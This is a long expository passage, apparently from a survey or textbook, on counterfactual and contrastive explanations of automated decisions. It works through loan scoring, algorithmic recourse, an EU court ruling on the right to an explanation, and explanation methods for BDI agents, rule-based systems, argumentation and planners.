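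The second result showed that the network depended on race. The same network assessed the white students, but their counterfactuals did not include race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual is no evidence that the model disregarded it.

### What stays inside the black box

The title of their paper is about the person who receives the explanation. She learns how the decision depended on facts about her, and can use that information without understanding the model. The lender may still have to look inside the model, because the efficient version of the search uses its gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input. Computing them normally requires access to the weights.

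Because the search runs the actual model, anyone can check the resulting statement by running the model again. This is an advantage over using a second program that only imitates the model, or a language model that writes its own counterfactuals, which may not match what it would do. But the check covers only inputs and outputs, so a counterfactual doesn't show which steps led to the decision. A lender that calculates scores with the formula and one that looks up the same scores in an enormous table would give identical counterfactuals for every applicant.

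Counterfactual explanations can also be unhelpful for images. Wachter and colleagues point out that searching for one is essentially the same as searching for an *adversarial perturbation*, the smallest change to a picture that makes a classifier give it a different label. These changes are often too faint for a person to see. The explanation "If these pixels had been slightly darker, the label would have been *fly*" may be true and describe the smallest change, yet be useless to the user. Wachter and colleagues conclude that it is at least as important for the altered input to be possible as for it to be close to the original.

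### Refused rather than referred

The loan rule shows how counterfactual and contrastive explanations differ, because it has three outcomes. "Why did you refuse me rather than refer me?" has a foil only 5 points away, and the answer is "because your income is 40 rather than 45". For "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", the difference is 10 points. "What would have had to be different?" does not specify an outcome, so a program that accepts any outcome except refusal will give the change needed for referral, because referral is nearer than approval.

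Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, count any change of outcome. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, generate explanations for homes that run on automation rules. They follow Wachter and colleagues in requiring one specific foil, since users typically want a particular result. For the loan, a specific foil seems clearly better. An applicant who hears that the decision "would have been different" with an income of 45 will think she would have got the money, when she would have got an appointment instead.

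Even when the foil is the same, a contrastive explanation can mention a single difference, such as the bee's four wings, but a counterfactual explanation has to include every change that the foil requires.

The contrastive definition also lacks the counterfactual search's requirement that the hypothetical situation be close to the actual one. Read literally, Miller's conditions therefore allow the absurd answer "we refused you rather than approving you because your income was 40 instead of 35". The third condition requires only some hypothetical situation in which an income of 35 is part of the cause of an approval. The case of an applicant with that income, five years in the job and a debt of 10 satisfies it, because she would score 50 and be approved. Requiring a close situation would exclude this answer.

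If the lender abolishes referral, most of these differences disappear. "Not refused" then means "approved", so a question that doesn't name a foil has only one possible foil, and the nearest input that changes the outcome is also the nearest that produces the foil. "If your income had been 50, we would have approved you" answers both questions. Loan examples in this literature usually have two outcomes, which may be why many authors use the two terms almost interchangeably. *The Hidden Assumptions* lists the restriction to two outcomes among the conditions these explanations depend on.

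### Validity and minimality

A counterfactual is *valid* if the altered input produces the stated output. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) measures validity as the share of people for whom the proposed change produces the target decision. This measure is easy to compute, but Amgoud and Cooper show that it captures only a weak form of validity.

A counterfactual explanation is *weakly valid* if the decision changes when the person changes the stated values and keeps all her others. It is *strongly valid* if anyone with the stated values gets the different decision, whatever their other values are. "Income 50" is only weakly valid for approval, because someone with that income, a debt of 10 and no time in the job scores 40, which is too low. If the lender's form accepts debts of up to 30, an income of 80 guarantees approval, but reaching it takes four times the increase in income that reaching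 50 does.

Amgoud and Cooper set out nine axioms for programs that generate counterfactuals and prove that some of them cannot all hold together. In particular, no program can always find an answer, cite only values that the actual case lacks, and be strongly valid, which means that the cited values guarantee a different outcome whatever the other values are. For example, a hall light might be on only when exactly one of its two switches is up. When both are down, "if the first switch were up" doesn't guarantee that the light would be on, because the second might be up too. The same is true of the second switch, and raising both leaves the light off. Amgoud and Cooper also show that nearly all existing methods are only weakly valid.

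Amgoud and Cooper also distinguish two forms of counterfactual. A *sufficient reason* states what would have changed the decision if it had been present, and a *necessary reason* states what would have changed it by being absent. In their example, a program recommends the beach on every hot day and never otherwise, so "if it had not been hot" covers both mild and freezing weather. They think necessary reasons suit people better because they are short. But the loan applicant has no necessary reason, because she would still be refused if her income were 41 instead of 40. The same will be true of most scores that add up numbers, so this recommendation seems to apply mainly to features with a few distinct values.

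*Minimality* is just as ambiguous. It can mean changing as few features as possible or moving the smallest total distance. An income of 50 changes one feature, whereas an income of 45 with a debt of 5 changes two by smaller amounts. With the first set of deviations above, the single change has the smaller total if we add absolute changes (1.25 against 1.63), but the pair does if we add squared changes (1.39 against 1.56). This technical choice therefore determines which advice the applicant receives.

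### Changing an input and acting in the world

Suppose the lender tells her "if your income had been 50, we would have approved you", and she finds a new job that pays 50. Her years in the job go back to zero, so her score is 50 + 0 − 10 = 40, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation was true because it assumed everything else on the form stayed the same, but it was wrong as advice, since a new job would have had to pay 60.

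Explaining why the lender refused her requires a model of the lender's program, and advising her on how to get the loan also requires a model of the world in which she acts. Researchers call helping people to reverse an unfavourable decision *algorithmic recourse*. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that methods like Wachter's identify the circumstances in which a person would get a favourable decision, but not the actions that would bring those circumstances about.

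Their main example has a helpful side effect instead of a harmful one. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires her salary plus five times her balance to reach $225,000, and hers comes to $200,000. If she changes one input and nothing else, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that she saves 30% of her salary, so that

balance = 0.3 × salary + U,

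where U stands for everything else that affects her balance. Karimi and colleagues find the effect of a raise in three steps, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. *Abduction.* Work out U from the known facts: 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500.
2. *Action.* Intervene to set her salary to a new value, say $85,000.
3. *Prediction.* Let the equation determine the rest. Her balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000.

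A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough. So they search for the lowest-cost action whose consequences change the decision, instead of the nearest input. They prove that this action costs no more than copying the changes from a counterfactual, if copying them would work. In general, copying the changes is certain to produce the intended input only if the variables the person acts on do not affect any others.

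*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out that the distance between inputs is also no longer a good guide to effort. In the savings example, the input with the higher salary and balance is further from the applicant's present situation than the one with only a higher balance, but reaching it takes about half the effort by Karimi and colleagues' measure.

Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on German credit records. For a man of 32 who wanted to borrow $1,938, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Their method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Across 50 people whom the model had rated as risky, the older approach recommended actions that took 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures assume that the causal graph and the equations they fitted to the data are correct, and the test did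 not follow any real borrowers.

The better-paid job is still hard to handle with this method because one action changes two inputs at once. Karimi and colleagues mention this case but leave it for future work.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and some uses don't need them. Suppose the applicant has been in her job for four years, but the lender's file mistakenly lists two. Correcting the file changes one input and leaves the rest alone, as their definition assumes. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) likewise treats counterfactual explanations without causal modelling as mainly useful for auditing and debugging a system, and much less useful for advising people.

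### Feasible actions and changing conditions

An answer can also recommend something that nobody could do. Recourse methods distinguish *feasibility*, whether the person can carry out the action, from *plausibility*, whether the resulting combination of values is realistic. A higher credit score is plausible for a given applicant because many people have one, but she can change her score only indirectly, such as through her savings. Karimi and colleagues therefore separate features that a person can act on, features that change only as a result of something else, and features such as race that must stay fixed. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* studies constraints that vary between individuals.

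According to *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), very few methods prioritize plausibility. *Fair Recourse for All* measures it by training a network to compress and reconstruct typical records, then checking how badly the network reconstructs the altered one. A large error suggests that the altered record is unusual, but doesn't show that the person could never reach it.

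The abduction step also assumes that U will be the same when the applicant comes back. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, object that recourse involves two decisions about the same person, possibly under different conditions. The applicant's rent might rise between applications, or a relative might fall ill. Their paper allows such hidden factors to partly persist and partly change, and provides methods for estimating the effects of recourse from records of the same people before and after they acted. This seems to describe an applicant's situation better, although few lenders are likely to have suitable records.

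The advice can also stop working because people follow it. Suppose thousands of applicants learn that clearing their debts brings approval, and clear them with undeclared loans from relatives. Having no recorded debt then stops being a sign that someone will repay, and once the lender updates its model, the same application may be rejected. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) finds that applicants may be rejected for this kind of reason even after doing what the explanation recommended. It advises lenders against relying on either standard counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse. Recommendations limited to actions that improve what the model is meant to predict, such as the ability to repay, remained valid under a broad range of assumptions.

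*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) likewise models how people's responses feed back into the lender's predictions, and gives conditions under which a lender can efficiently find a stable policy. But it assumes that the lender knows the causal model, and leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work. Not knowing the causal model is the main obstacle in practice, because a lender can know its own scoring rule exactly but has no equally reliable equations for its customers' careers and savings. At the very least, it could say what its counterfactual holds constant, as in "an income of 50, with the same time in your job and the same debt".

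### Choosing among the answers

Several true, feasible answers usually remain. Trapp and colleagues' program generally discards changes that the user cannot control, such as the weather, and then scores the remaining candidates on four measures: how many things change, how far they change, how their timing compares and how unusual the states involved are. It combines the scores by comparing each candidate with a hypothetical best one. The ranking is explicit, so people can criticize it, but it depends on how the designer defines and weights the measures.

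No general standard exists for this choice. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that there are no clear guidelines on which measure of a counterfactual to use, beyond checking validity. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different answers, so that a person who cannot change one thing may be able to change another. A reasonable reply to the loan applicant would list the three single changes and include a warning about new jobs. Because the rule is so short, the lender could even give her the formula, from which she could work out every counterfactual.

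### The Court of Justice on varied data

European law now affects how companies answer such questions. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, she received information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

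The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, and they proposed counterfactuals partly to work around that gap. The Court held in February 2025 that there is "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. Three inputs and a threshold are presumably simple enough to meet it, but a neural network's weights are not.

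In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Court says that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This wording permits such an explanation without requiring it, and leaves the assessment to the Austrian court. The Court's formal ruling at the end of the judgment does not mention varied data.

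The Court also does not say in this paragraph that one counterfactual is enough. Just before it, the Court requires an explanation that lets the person understand which of her personal data the company used. A loan applicant who was told "If your income had been 50, we would have approved you" would not learn that the lender had also counted her debt and her years in the job. A set of answers that varied each input in turn would come closer to what the Court describes.

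## Agents that keep a record of their options

The Court of Justice expects companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. This is easiest when a program stores its options and their conditions in a form people can read. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, such as the coffee agent, are the clearest existing example. A programmer gives the agent a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps, which may set further goals. The library lists the alternatives before the agent chooses, so an explanation program can look up the foil.

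### Goal-plan trees

A *goal-plan tree* represents such a library. Its end points are actions. Each action can have preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and postconditions, which are true afterwards. Every other node is a goal, with branches for the subgoals or actions that achieve it. Winikoff uses five types of goal node, which differ in what the agent does with the branches.

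| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| *all* | Carries out every branch, in any order |
| *seq* | Carries out every branch in a fixed order |
| *one* | Picks one branch whose condition is true |
| *sone* | Checks the branches in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition is true |
| *xone* | Takes the only available branch, because the conditions exclude one another |

The last three are choices, and their type affects what an explanation should include. At a *one* node, the agent may have passed over available branches, so its preferences matter. At a *sone* node, preferences don't matter because the order of the branches determines the choice, and the explanation only needs to rule out the branches earlier in the order. At an *xone* node, the condition of the chosen branch implies that the others were unavailable.

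The coffee tree looks like this:

- Get coffee (*one*)
  - If a staff card is available: get kitchen coffee (*seq*)
    - Get a staff card (*one*)
      - If the agent has its own card: get own card
      - If a colleague is available: get colleague's card
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee
  - If Ann is in her office: get office coffee (*seq*)
    - Go to the office, take a pod, get coffee
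  - If the agent has money: get shop coffee (*seq*)
    - Go to the shop, pay, get coffee

### Desires, beliefs and valuings

An answer can cite three kinds of reason, which Winikoff and colleagues took from the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on how people explain behaviour. A *desire* is a goal the agent was pursuing. A *belief* is a condition the agent took to be true or false. A *valuing* is a positive or negative attitude to an action or its result, such as liking snow. In the program, it is a preference for one branch over another.

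The contrastive version uses only desires, beliefs and valuings as reasons. Their original method, which answered only plain why-questions, also used preparation and failed attempts. An example of preparation is "I went to the kitchen because I have to be there to get coffee". If Jo walks to Ann's office to get coffee, finds that Ann has left for a meeting and then goes to the shop, the answer includes the failed attempt.

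### Why the agent got its own card

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. Unlike Jo, this agent prefers free kitchen coffee to good coffee from the shop. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

Winikoff's algorithm first collects all the reasons for the action:

1. *Desires.* It collects the goals above the action in the tree, but leaves out the choice nodes, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
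2. *Beliefs that made the action possible.* It collects the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it, except those that an earlier step was bound to bring about. It also collects the conditions on the branches leading down to the action.
3. *Beliefs that ruled out alternatives.* At each choice above the action, it collects the false conditions that blocked other branches, as the type of node requires.
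4. *Valuings.* If another branch of a *one* node was available, it records that the agent preferred the branch it took.

This gives six reasons. If the question names a foil, the algorithm filters these reasons. It finds the *closest common ancestor* of the fact and the foil, the lowest node in the tree that has both beneath it. It drops goals and conditions that apply to both actions, because they cannot explain why the agent did one and not the other. It also drops choices above this node, but keeps the choice at the node itself, because the paths to the fact and the foil separate there.

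The filter also removes the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. A person who asks "why X and not F?" implies that X was the first thing to surprise her, so the program can assume that she accepts whatever came before it.

When the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the closest common ancestor is the goal of getting a staff card. The only reasons left are that the agent had its own card and preferred using it. The table compares this answer with the one for the shop.

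| Reason | Kind | Kept if the foil is a colleague's card | Kept if the foil is going to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No | Yes |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No | Yes |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No | Yes |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No | Yes |

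### Why it did not go to the shop

The last column follows from Winikoff's published rules, though he does not work through the shop question himself. Getting the card and going to the shop have only one ancestor in common, the top goal of getting coffee. This goal is a choice node with no condition of its own, so it contributed no desire or belief for the filter to remove. Getting the card was the agent's first action, so there are no earlier preconditions to remove either. The filter keeps the reasons attached to the choice at the closest common ancestor, which is also the top goal, so the contrastive answer has the same six reasons as the full one. How much a contrast shortens an answer therefore depends on how close the foil is to the fact in the tree.

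Two of the six reasons do not belong in an answer about the shop. Ann's absence fails Lipton's difference condition, because she would have been out whether the agent went to the kitchen or the shop. The rules keep this reason because they cover every branch the agent did not take at the closest common ancestor. They would drop it if they covered only the branch leading to the foil. The preference for the agent's own card over a colleague's is also irrelevant to the shop. To remove it, the program would have to treat the question as about kitchen coffee in general instead of about the card.

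### Valid foils and unnamed foils

A *valid foil* should be something the agent did not do but could have done in place of the fact. Checking this directly would require searching the agent's possible runs, so Winikoff tests the shape of the tree instead. The closest common ancestor of the fact and the foil must be a choice node, and each must be a possible first action on its own side of that choice. Getting the agent's own card has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop isn't one, because the agent would have to go there first.

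The test ignores whether the conditions were true, so going to Ann's office is a valid foil even when she is out.

But the test excludes the natural question "Why did you go to the kitchen rather than the shop?" The question has no valid foil because the agent gets a card before going to the kitchen. This exclusion fits the assumption that people ask about the first action that surprised them. However, someone who meets the agent in the kitchen may not have seen it get the card. The program could handle her question by treating it as a question about the first step of the kitchen branch.

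When a question leaves the foil implicit, the algorithm works out the answer for every valid foil and takes the union of those answers, so it includes any reason that appears in at least one of them. This is cautious, but it can undo the benefit of the contrast. For the agent's own card, the shop answer alone contains all six reasons, so the union does too. For "why did you go to the kitchen?", there are no valid foils, so the union is empty. The program would then have to give the full answer or ask the person what she had expected.

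### A test on 1,000 random trees

To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, with two to five branches at each goal. He based these settings on a 22-node tree for a pancake-making robot. For each action in each tree, his program made up a run in which the agent performed it. The program assigned truth values to the other branches' conditions, at random where the type of node allowed it. It then counted the reasons in the full answer and in the contrastive answer for every valid foil.

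Once the full answer had more than ten reasons, the median contrastive answer stayed about the same size as the full answer grew. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter than full answers for two trees from a competition for agents of this kind, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

The filter can only remove reasons, so the test could not have found that contrasts make answers longer. Its contribution is the finding that the length of contrastive answers levels off, which matters for large systems. Part of this levelling-off probably has little to do with the foil. Every action in the random trees has a precondition, so the full answer tends to grow with each step the agent has already taken, while the contrastive answer keeps only the precondition of the action in question.

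The test also gives all valid foils equal weight, though people may ask about some far more often than others. The paper's supplement lists the coffee example as a reduction from six reasons to two. That is correct when the foil is a colleague's card, but the other two valid foils, Ann's office and the shop, give no reduction. Counting reasons also does not measure whether people find the shorter answers better, which Winikoff tested separately.

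### Finding the event that blocked the foil

A false condition is often only part of what a person wants to know. If the agent replies that Ann was not in her office, she may ask when it found that out. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, answer contrastive questions with events from the agent's log. Their method is for AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents, and has four steps:

1. Find the plan that produced the fact.
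2. Find the plans that include the foil among their steps, and choose the one whose trigger and conditions are most similar to those of the actual plan.
3. List the conditions that the foil's plan required and the actual plan did not.
4. For each of these conditions, search backwards through the log for the last event that made it false before the agent chose its plan.

In one example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. Both plans require the robot to be at the fridge, but only the foil, the plan to get a beer from the fridge, requires beer to be there. The robot logged that it dropped its belief that beer was available just before it placed the order, and that event explains its choice.

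Davies and Esfandiari report only one differing condition, but their listing of the robot's code has a second. The plan for taking a beer from the fridge also requires that the robot is not already holding one. The omission does no harm, because the condition was true and no event in the log made it false.

A comparison of conditions can't explain a choice between two available options. When the coffee agent could have used either card, no event had blocked the colleague's card, so the fourth step returns nothing. Winikoff's valuings cover this case, but the log handles changes over time better. If the agent fetches coffee twice in a morning and Ann leaves in between, each reason needs a time. Winikoff's definition includes one, though he omits it from most of the paper.

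Dennis and Oren also use the record of a run, but their dialogue lets the person find the point of disagreement. Davies and Esfandiari object that she may have to ask many follow-up questions to find it.

### Guessing the foil in a rule-based office

Many automated homes and offices use a list of rules rather than a tree of goals. A rule *fires*, or carries out its action, when its conditions are met. A person usually asks about a device, such as a light, without saying what she expected it to do. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) describes a program that guesses which rule she expected to fire.

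In the first test case, a status light outside a meeting room is orange because people are still inside. Alice thinks the meeting is over and asks about the light. The program leaves out any rule that would also have turned the light orange, then scores the rest on four measures: how many conditions they share with the rule that fired, whether Alice wrote them, how often they have fired, and how often the program has explained them. It combines the measures by comparing each rule with an imaginary best and worst candidate.

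| Candidate rule | Similarity of conditions | Alice wrote it | Times fired | Times explained | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green if the room is empty | 0.33 | Yes | 65 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Blue if rain is expected at lunchtime | 0 | No | 4 | 4 | 0.36 |
| Off in the evening | 0 | Yes | 90 | 0 | 0.45 |

The program correctly picks green. It tells Alice that the light is orange instead of green because the sensors detected that the room was occupied.

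In the second test case, Bob expects the light to be blue, because he wrote the rule about rain and it is raining at lunchtime. The program correctly predicts this expectation, but gives him the same reason it gave Alice. The reason works for Alice because the green rule requires an empty room, but it doesn't help Bob, since the conditions of both his rule and the rule about meetings seem to have been met. He needs to know why the rule about meetings prevailed over his, for example because it fired later. Giving him Alice's reason is like saying that Elizabeth opened the door instead of turning on the air conditioning because she was hot.

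The program's template causes the fault. When one rule fires and the person expected another, the template lists only the conditions of the rule that fired. When no rule has fired, the program uses a different template that lists the unmet conditions of the expected rule, which does answer the question. Guessing the right foil is therefore not enough to make an answer contrastive.

The evidence for the guesses is also thin. Herbold and colleagues wrote all four test cases themselves, decided what Alice and Bob expected, and made up the numbers of firings and earlier explanations. Their program does not handle cases where someone expects a rule that has since been deleted, though they suggest a database of old rules could solve this.

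### Reading the foil off a conflict

*Formal argumentation* makes it easier to find possible foils because it records conflicts explicitly. The program has a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which others. It can accept a group of arguments if no member attacks another and the group counterattacks every argument that attacks a member. There may be several such groups.

Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, adapt an example from the Dutch police, who use argumentation programs for some high-volume tasks. A complaint about a web shop normally leads to an investigation. If the police investigate and the shop's web address is suspicious, the program concludes that the shop is fraudulent. Each of these rules has an exception, which can itself be defeated:

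- If someone withdraws the complaint, there is no investigation. But a complaint cannot be withdrawn if the police already know the shop's owner.
- If the web address is registered with the chamber of commerce, the program does not conclude that the shop is fraudulent. But the registration does not count if it was recently retracted.

Suppose the program accepts that the shop is fraudulent. The full explanation is the two arguments that defend this conclusion: the complaint cannot be withdrawn, and the address does not count as registered. If someone asks why the program reached this conclusion rather than accepting the exception about complaints, the answer is only the first argument. If they ask the same about the exception for registration, the answer is only the second.

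Borg and Bex get these answers by taking the arguments that are both reasons for accepting the fact and reasons for rejecting the foil. If the two sets of reasons had no arguments in common, the answer would consist of two separate explanations, as MYCIN's did when physicians compared two drugs. Borg and Bex prove that, for an accepted fact, the sets have nothing in common only if nothing attacks the fact or if the fact does not attack the foil, directly or indirectly.

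When the question doesn't name a foil, Borg and Bex use all the arguments that directly attack the fact. For the web shop, these are the two exceptions, so the answer contains both reasons and is as long as the full explanation. The coffee agent's union of foils has the same problem. The program can use the conflicts to find possible foils, but not to determine which one the person has in mind, and the conflicts may not include that foil in the form the person would use. A shopkeeper would probably ask why the program classified his shop as fraudulent rather than honest, but the example has no argument for "the shop is honest", only the exceptions that would block the charge. Borg and Bex acknowledge that no single strategy for finding the foil suits every application.

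### What someone has to write down

All these methods require someone to write the plans, rules or arguments. This is little work for the coffee agent, and its explanations take little computation. Winikoff and colleagues give an algorithm for plain explanations whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. But an explanation built from the tree can use only the goals and conditions that the programmer chose to include. "A staff card was available" makes sense to a visitor because the programmer treated that as one condition. If the condition were called "C17" instead, the algorithm would still work, but its explanation would be useless to her.

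The preferences are a more serious weakness. If a branch of a *one* node was available and the agent took another, Winikoff's algorithm reports that the agent preferred the one it took, without looking up a stored ranking. "I used my own card because I preferred it" then adds very little to the fact that the agent used it. The explanation may also be false. If the agent takes the first available branch in a fixed order, but the programmer labelled the node *one* instead of *sone*, the explanation will include a preference that played no part in the choice.

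Winikoff and colleagues' earlier work partly fixes this. It labels each kind of coffee with its quality, cost and distance, so the program can explain that it chose the kitchen, despite the poorer coffee, because it was cheaper and closer. Winikoff notes that these labels would be easy to add to the contrastive version. In the published example, however, only the three kinds of coffee have labels, so the program still couldn't explain why it preferred its own staff card to the other.

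Even with labels everywhere, the person could ask why cost matters more than quality. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, want agents to understand how their users rank moral values and to explain decisions in terms of those values. An answer could then refer to the user's own priorities, which would tell her where the ranking came from but would not show that it is good.

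The program can explain even less when an option is missing from the tree. Suppose a vending machine in the corridor sells coffee, but the programmer didn't know about it. If someone asks why the agent went to the kitchen rather than to the machine, the algorithm cannot find a common ancestor, because the machine is not in the tree. As with the octopus, the program can only report that the machine was not one of its options. The tree records only the options that someone put there, so the program cannot report whether the programmer rejected the machine or never thought of it.

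## Planners and learned policies: working out the alternative afterwards

A goal-plan tree can only be used to explain options that someone wrote into it. A planner generates its options by searching for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It is given the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions, including what each action needs and changes. There are usually far too many possible plans to examine, so the planner stops after examining some of them. If a person then asks about a plan it never examined, the program has no record of that plan and has to work out what it would have been.

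Suppose a hospital robot has to take a blood sample to the laboratory within 12 minutes. It goes by the main corridor, which takes 9 minutes, and a nurse asks why it didn't use the ramp, which is shorter. The ramp takes 7 minutes, but the climb would drain the battery enough to require a 4-minute recharge, making 11 minutes in total. That is a good reason to use the corridor, but whether it is why the robot did so depends on how its planner works.

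### Why the planner rejected the ramp and why the ramp is worse

If the planner worked out the time for every route and took the fastest, then it rejected the ramp because the ramp would take 11 minutes. But many planners stop at the first plan that is good enough. If this one tried the corridor first and found that it met the deadline, it never considered the ramp. Or perhaps a technician marked the ramp as closed during repairs last month and forgot to reopen it on the robot's map, so the planner excluded the ramp. The ramp would take 11 minutes in all three cases, but that explains the planner's choice only in the first.

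If the hospital buys a charger that needs only 1 minute, the ramp will take 8 minutes, and the planner that compares all routes will switch to it. The other two will keep using the corridor. A nurse who had accepted "the ramp takes 11 minutes" as the reason for choosing the corridor would wrongly expect them to switch too.

With the new charger, the ramp is also no longer worse, but there is still a reason why two of the planners don't use it. Similarly, when two plans are equally good and the planner takes whichever it finds first, the order in which it finds them explains its choice.

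People can need either kind of reason. A nurse deciding whether to send the robot up the ramp next time needs to know the travel time, while a technician wondering why the robot never takes the ramp needs to know about the map. Most methods that compute the foil after the question is asked give only the kind of reason the nurse needs.

### Replanning with the foil as a constraint

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues answer a question about a plan by having the planner produce another plan that contains what the person expected. They first showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected their questions. Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 were contrastive questions about a particular choice in the plan. In the most common kind, with 75 examples, people asked why the plan included an action rather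 than leaving it out.

Their method works as follows:

1. The person chooses one of seven forms of question, such as "why is this action not used, rather than being used?", and fills in the action.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint and adds it to the description of the planning problem.
3. The original planner solves the changed problem.
4. Another program checks that the new plan is also valid for the original problem.
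5. The person sees both plans side by side with their costs. Colours mark the actions that are new, missing or rescheduled. She can then ask another question about either plan.

In the second step, the program requires an action by inventing a fact, "this action has been done", that only the action can make true, and adding it to the goal. To forbid an action, it invents the fact "this action has not been done", which is true at the start, becomes false if the action occurs, and must be true at the end. The result is an ordinary planning problem, so the planner needs no modification.

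In Krarup and colleagues' main example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets, and the plan takes about 20 minutes. After preparing shelf 1 for a pallet, Tom drives on to shelf 2, where it has nothing to do. If a user asks why, the program forbids this move and replans. The new plan takes 23.5 minutes because Tom now blocks Jerry from reaching shelf 1 and has to fetch the second pallet itself.

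For the hospital robot, the constraint is that the plan must use the ramp. The planner adds the recharge, which the nurse had not thought of, and produces a plan that takes 11 minutes. Compared with the original plan, this one saves 2 minutes of driving but adds 4 minutes of charging.

Miller wants a contrastive explanation to give the difference rather than two complete accounts, so two plans side by side do not quite qualify. The colours show which steps differ, but the person still has to work out which of them matter. Krarup and colleagues tested this part of the display with 20 volunteers. The ten who saw colours and highlighted costs were more satisfied than the ten who saw only the plans. One participant still wanted an explanation "showing the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". The method can't provide this, as the researchers acknowledge, because it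 works with any suitable planner and so doesn't show how a particular one searches.

### Completing the foil

"Use the ramp" leaves the rest of the plan open. The robot could recharge for 4 minutes or for 20, and comparing the corridor with the longer version would make the corridor look better than it is. A fair comparison uses the best plan that contains the foil, so the planner should search at least as hard for this plan as it did for the original.

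The program also has to decide how much of the original plan to keep. In the warehouse, Tom stands next to the second pallet early on, and a user may wonder why it doesn't pick the pallet up. If the program only requires Tom to load this pallet at some point, the planner finds a plan that takes 23.5 minutes. If it keeps the original plan up to that moment and has Tom load the pallet instead of preparing the shelf, no plan works, because both robots are then carrying pallets, no shelf is ready, and a robot can't prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet. The user therefore learns either that her idea would take three and a half minutes longer or that it is impossible. Each answer is correct for its version of the foil, so the program should report which version it used.

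A planner can also satisfy the constraint without doing what the person had in mind. In response to the question of why Tom did not prepare shelf 4, the planner produced a plan in which he prepares it, nobody uses it, and the rest of the work goes on as before. Krarup and colleagues then added the requirement that the action must contribute to a goal. In the resulting 29-minute plan, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again. This meets the new requirement, but the plan would work without the stop. The researchers leave open how to ensure that a suggested action does something useful. They also question whether this should always be required, because the user may have preferences that the stated goal doesn't include.

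### Time, failures and better plans

Replanning is only practical if people don't have to wait too long. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 planning problems and gave the planner 3 minutes for each question, or 6 for those about one hard problem. The median increase in planning time was below 4 seconds for every problem, although individual questions ranged from 245 seconds faster to 117 seconds slower.

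The failures are more worrying. The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions, including 30 of the 120 that removed an action, the kind people had asked most often. Twenty of these 30 failures came from two small problems about scheduling astronauts' work, where every removal failed. The astronauts may be unable to do without those actions, but the planner did not prove this. After such a failure, the program can truthfully report only that it found no plan in the time allowed.

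Follow-up questions add further constraints. In another test, the planner still solved 20 of 30 problems after 12 questions in a row. It ran out of time within the first five questions on only three problems, and users who had the full display asked an average of about five questions.

Sometimes the plan with the foil turned out better than the original. Adding a constraint can only rule out plans, so a better plan proves that the original was not the best possible. In one warehouse problem, the constraint from a random question cut the length of the plan from about 256 to 171. When a user's question leads to a better plan, the program should tell her that her suggestion is an improvement.

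### Foils that conflict with a goal

The nurse may also ask why the robot didn't collect a second sample from the clinic on its way. The detour adds 5 minutes, so the trip would take 14 minutes by the corridor and 16 by the ramp. No plan can include the clinic and meet the 12-minute deadline. Replanning shows only that no such plan exists, and Krarup and colleagues leave explaining why to other work. The usual remedy, according to Čyras and colleagues, is to name a set of requirements that cannot all be met together and suggest relaxing one.

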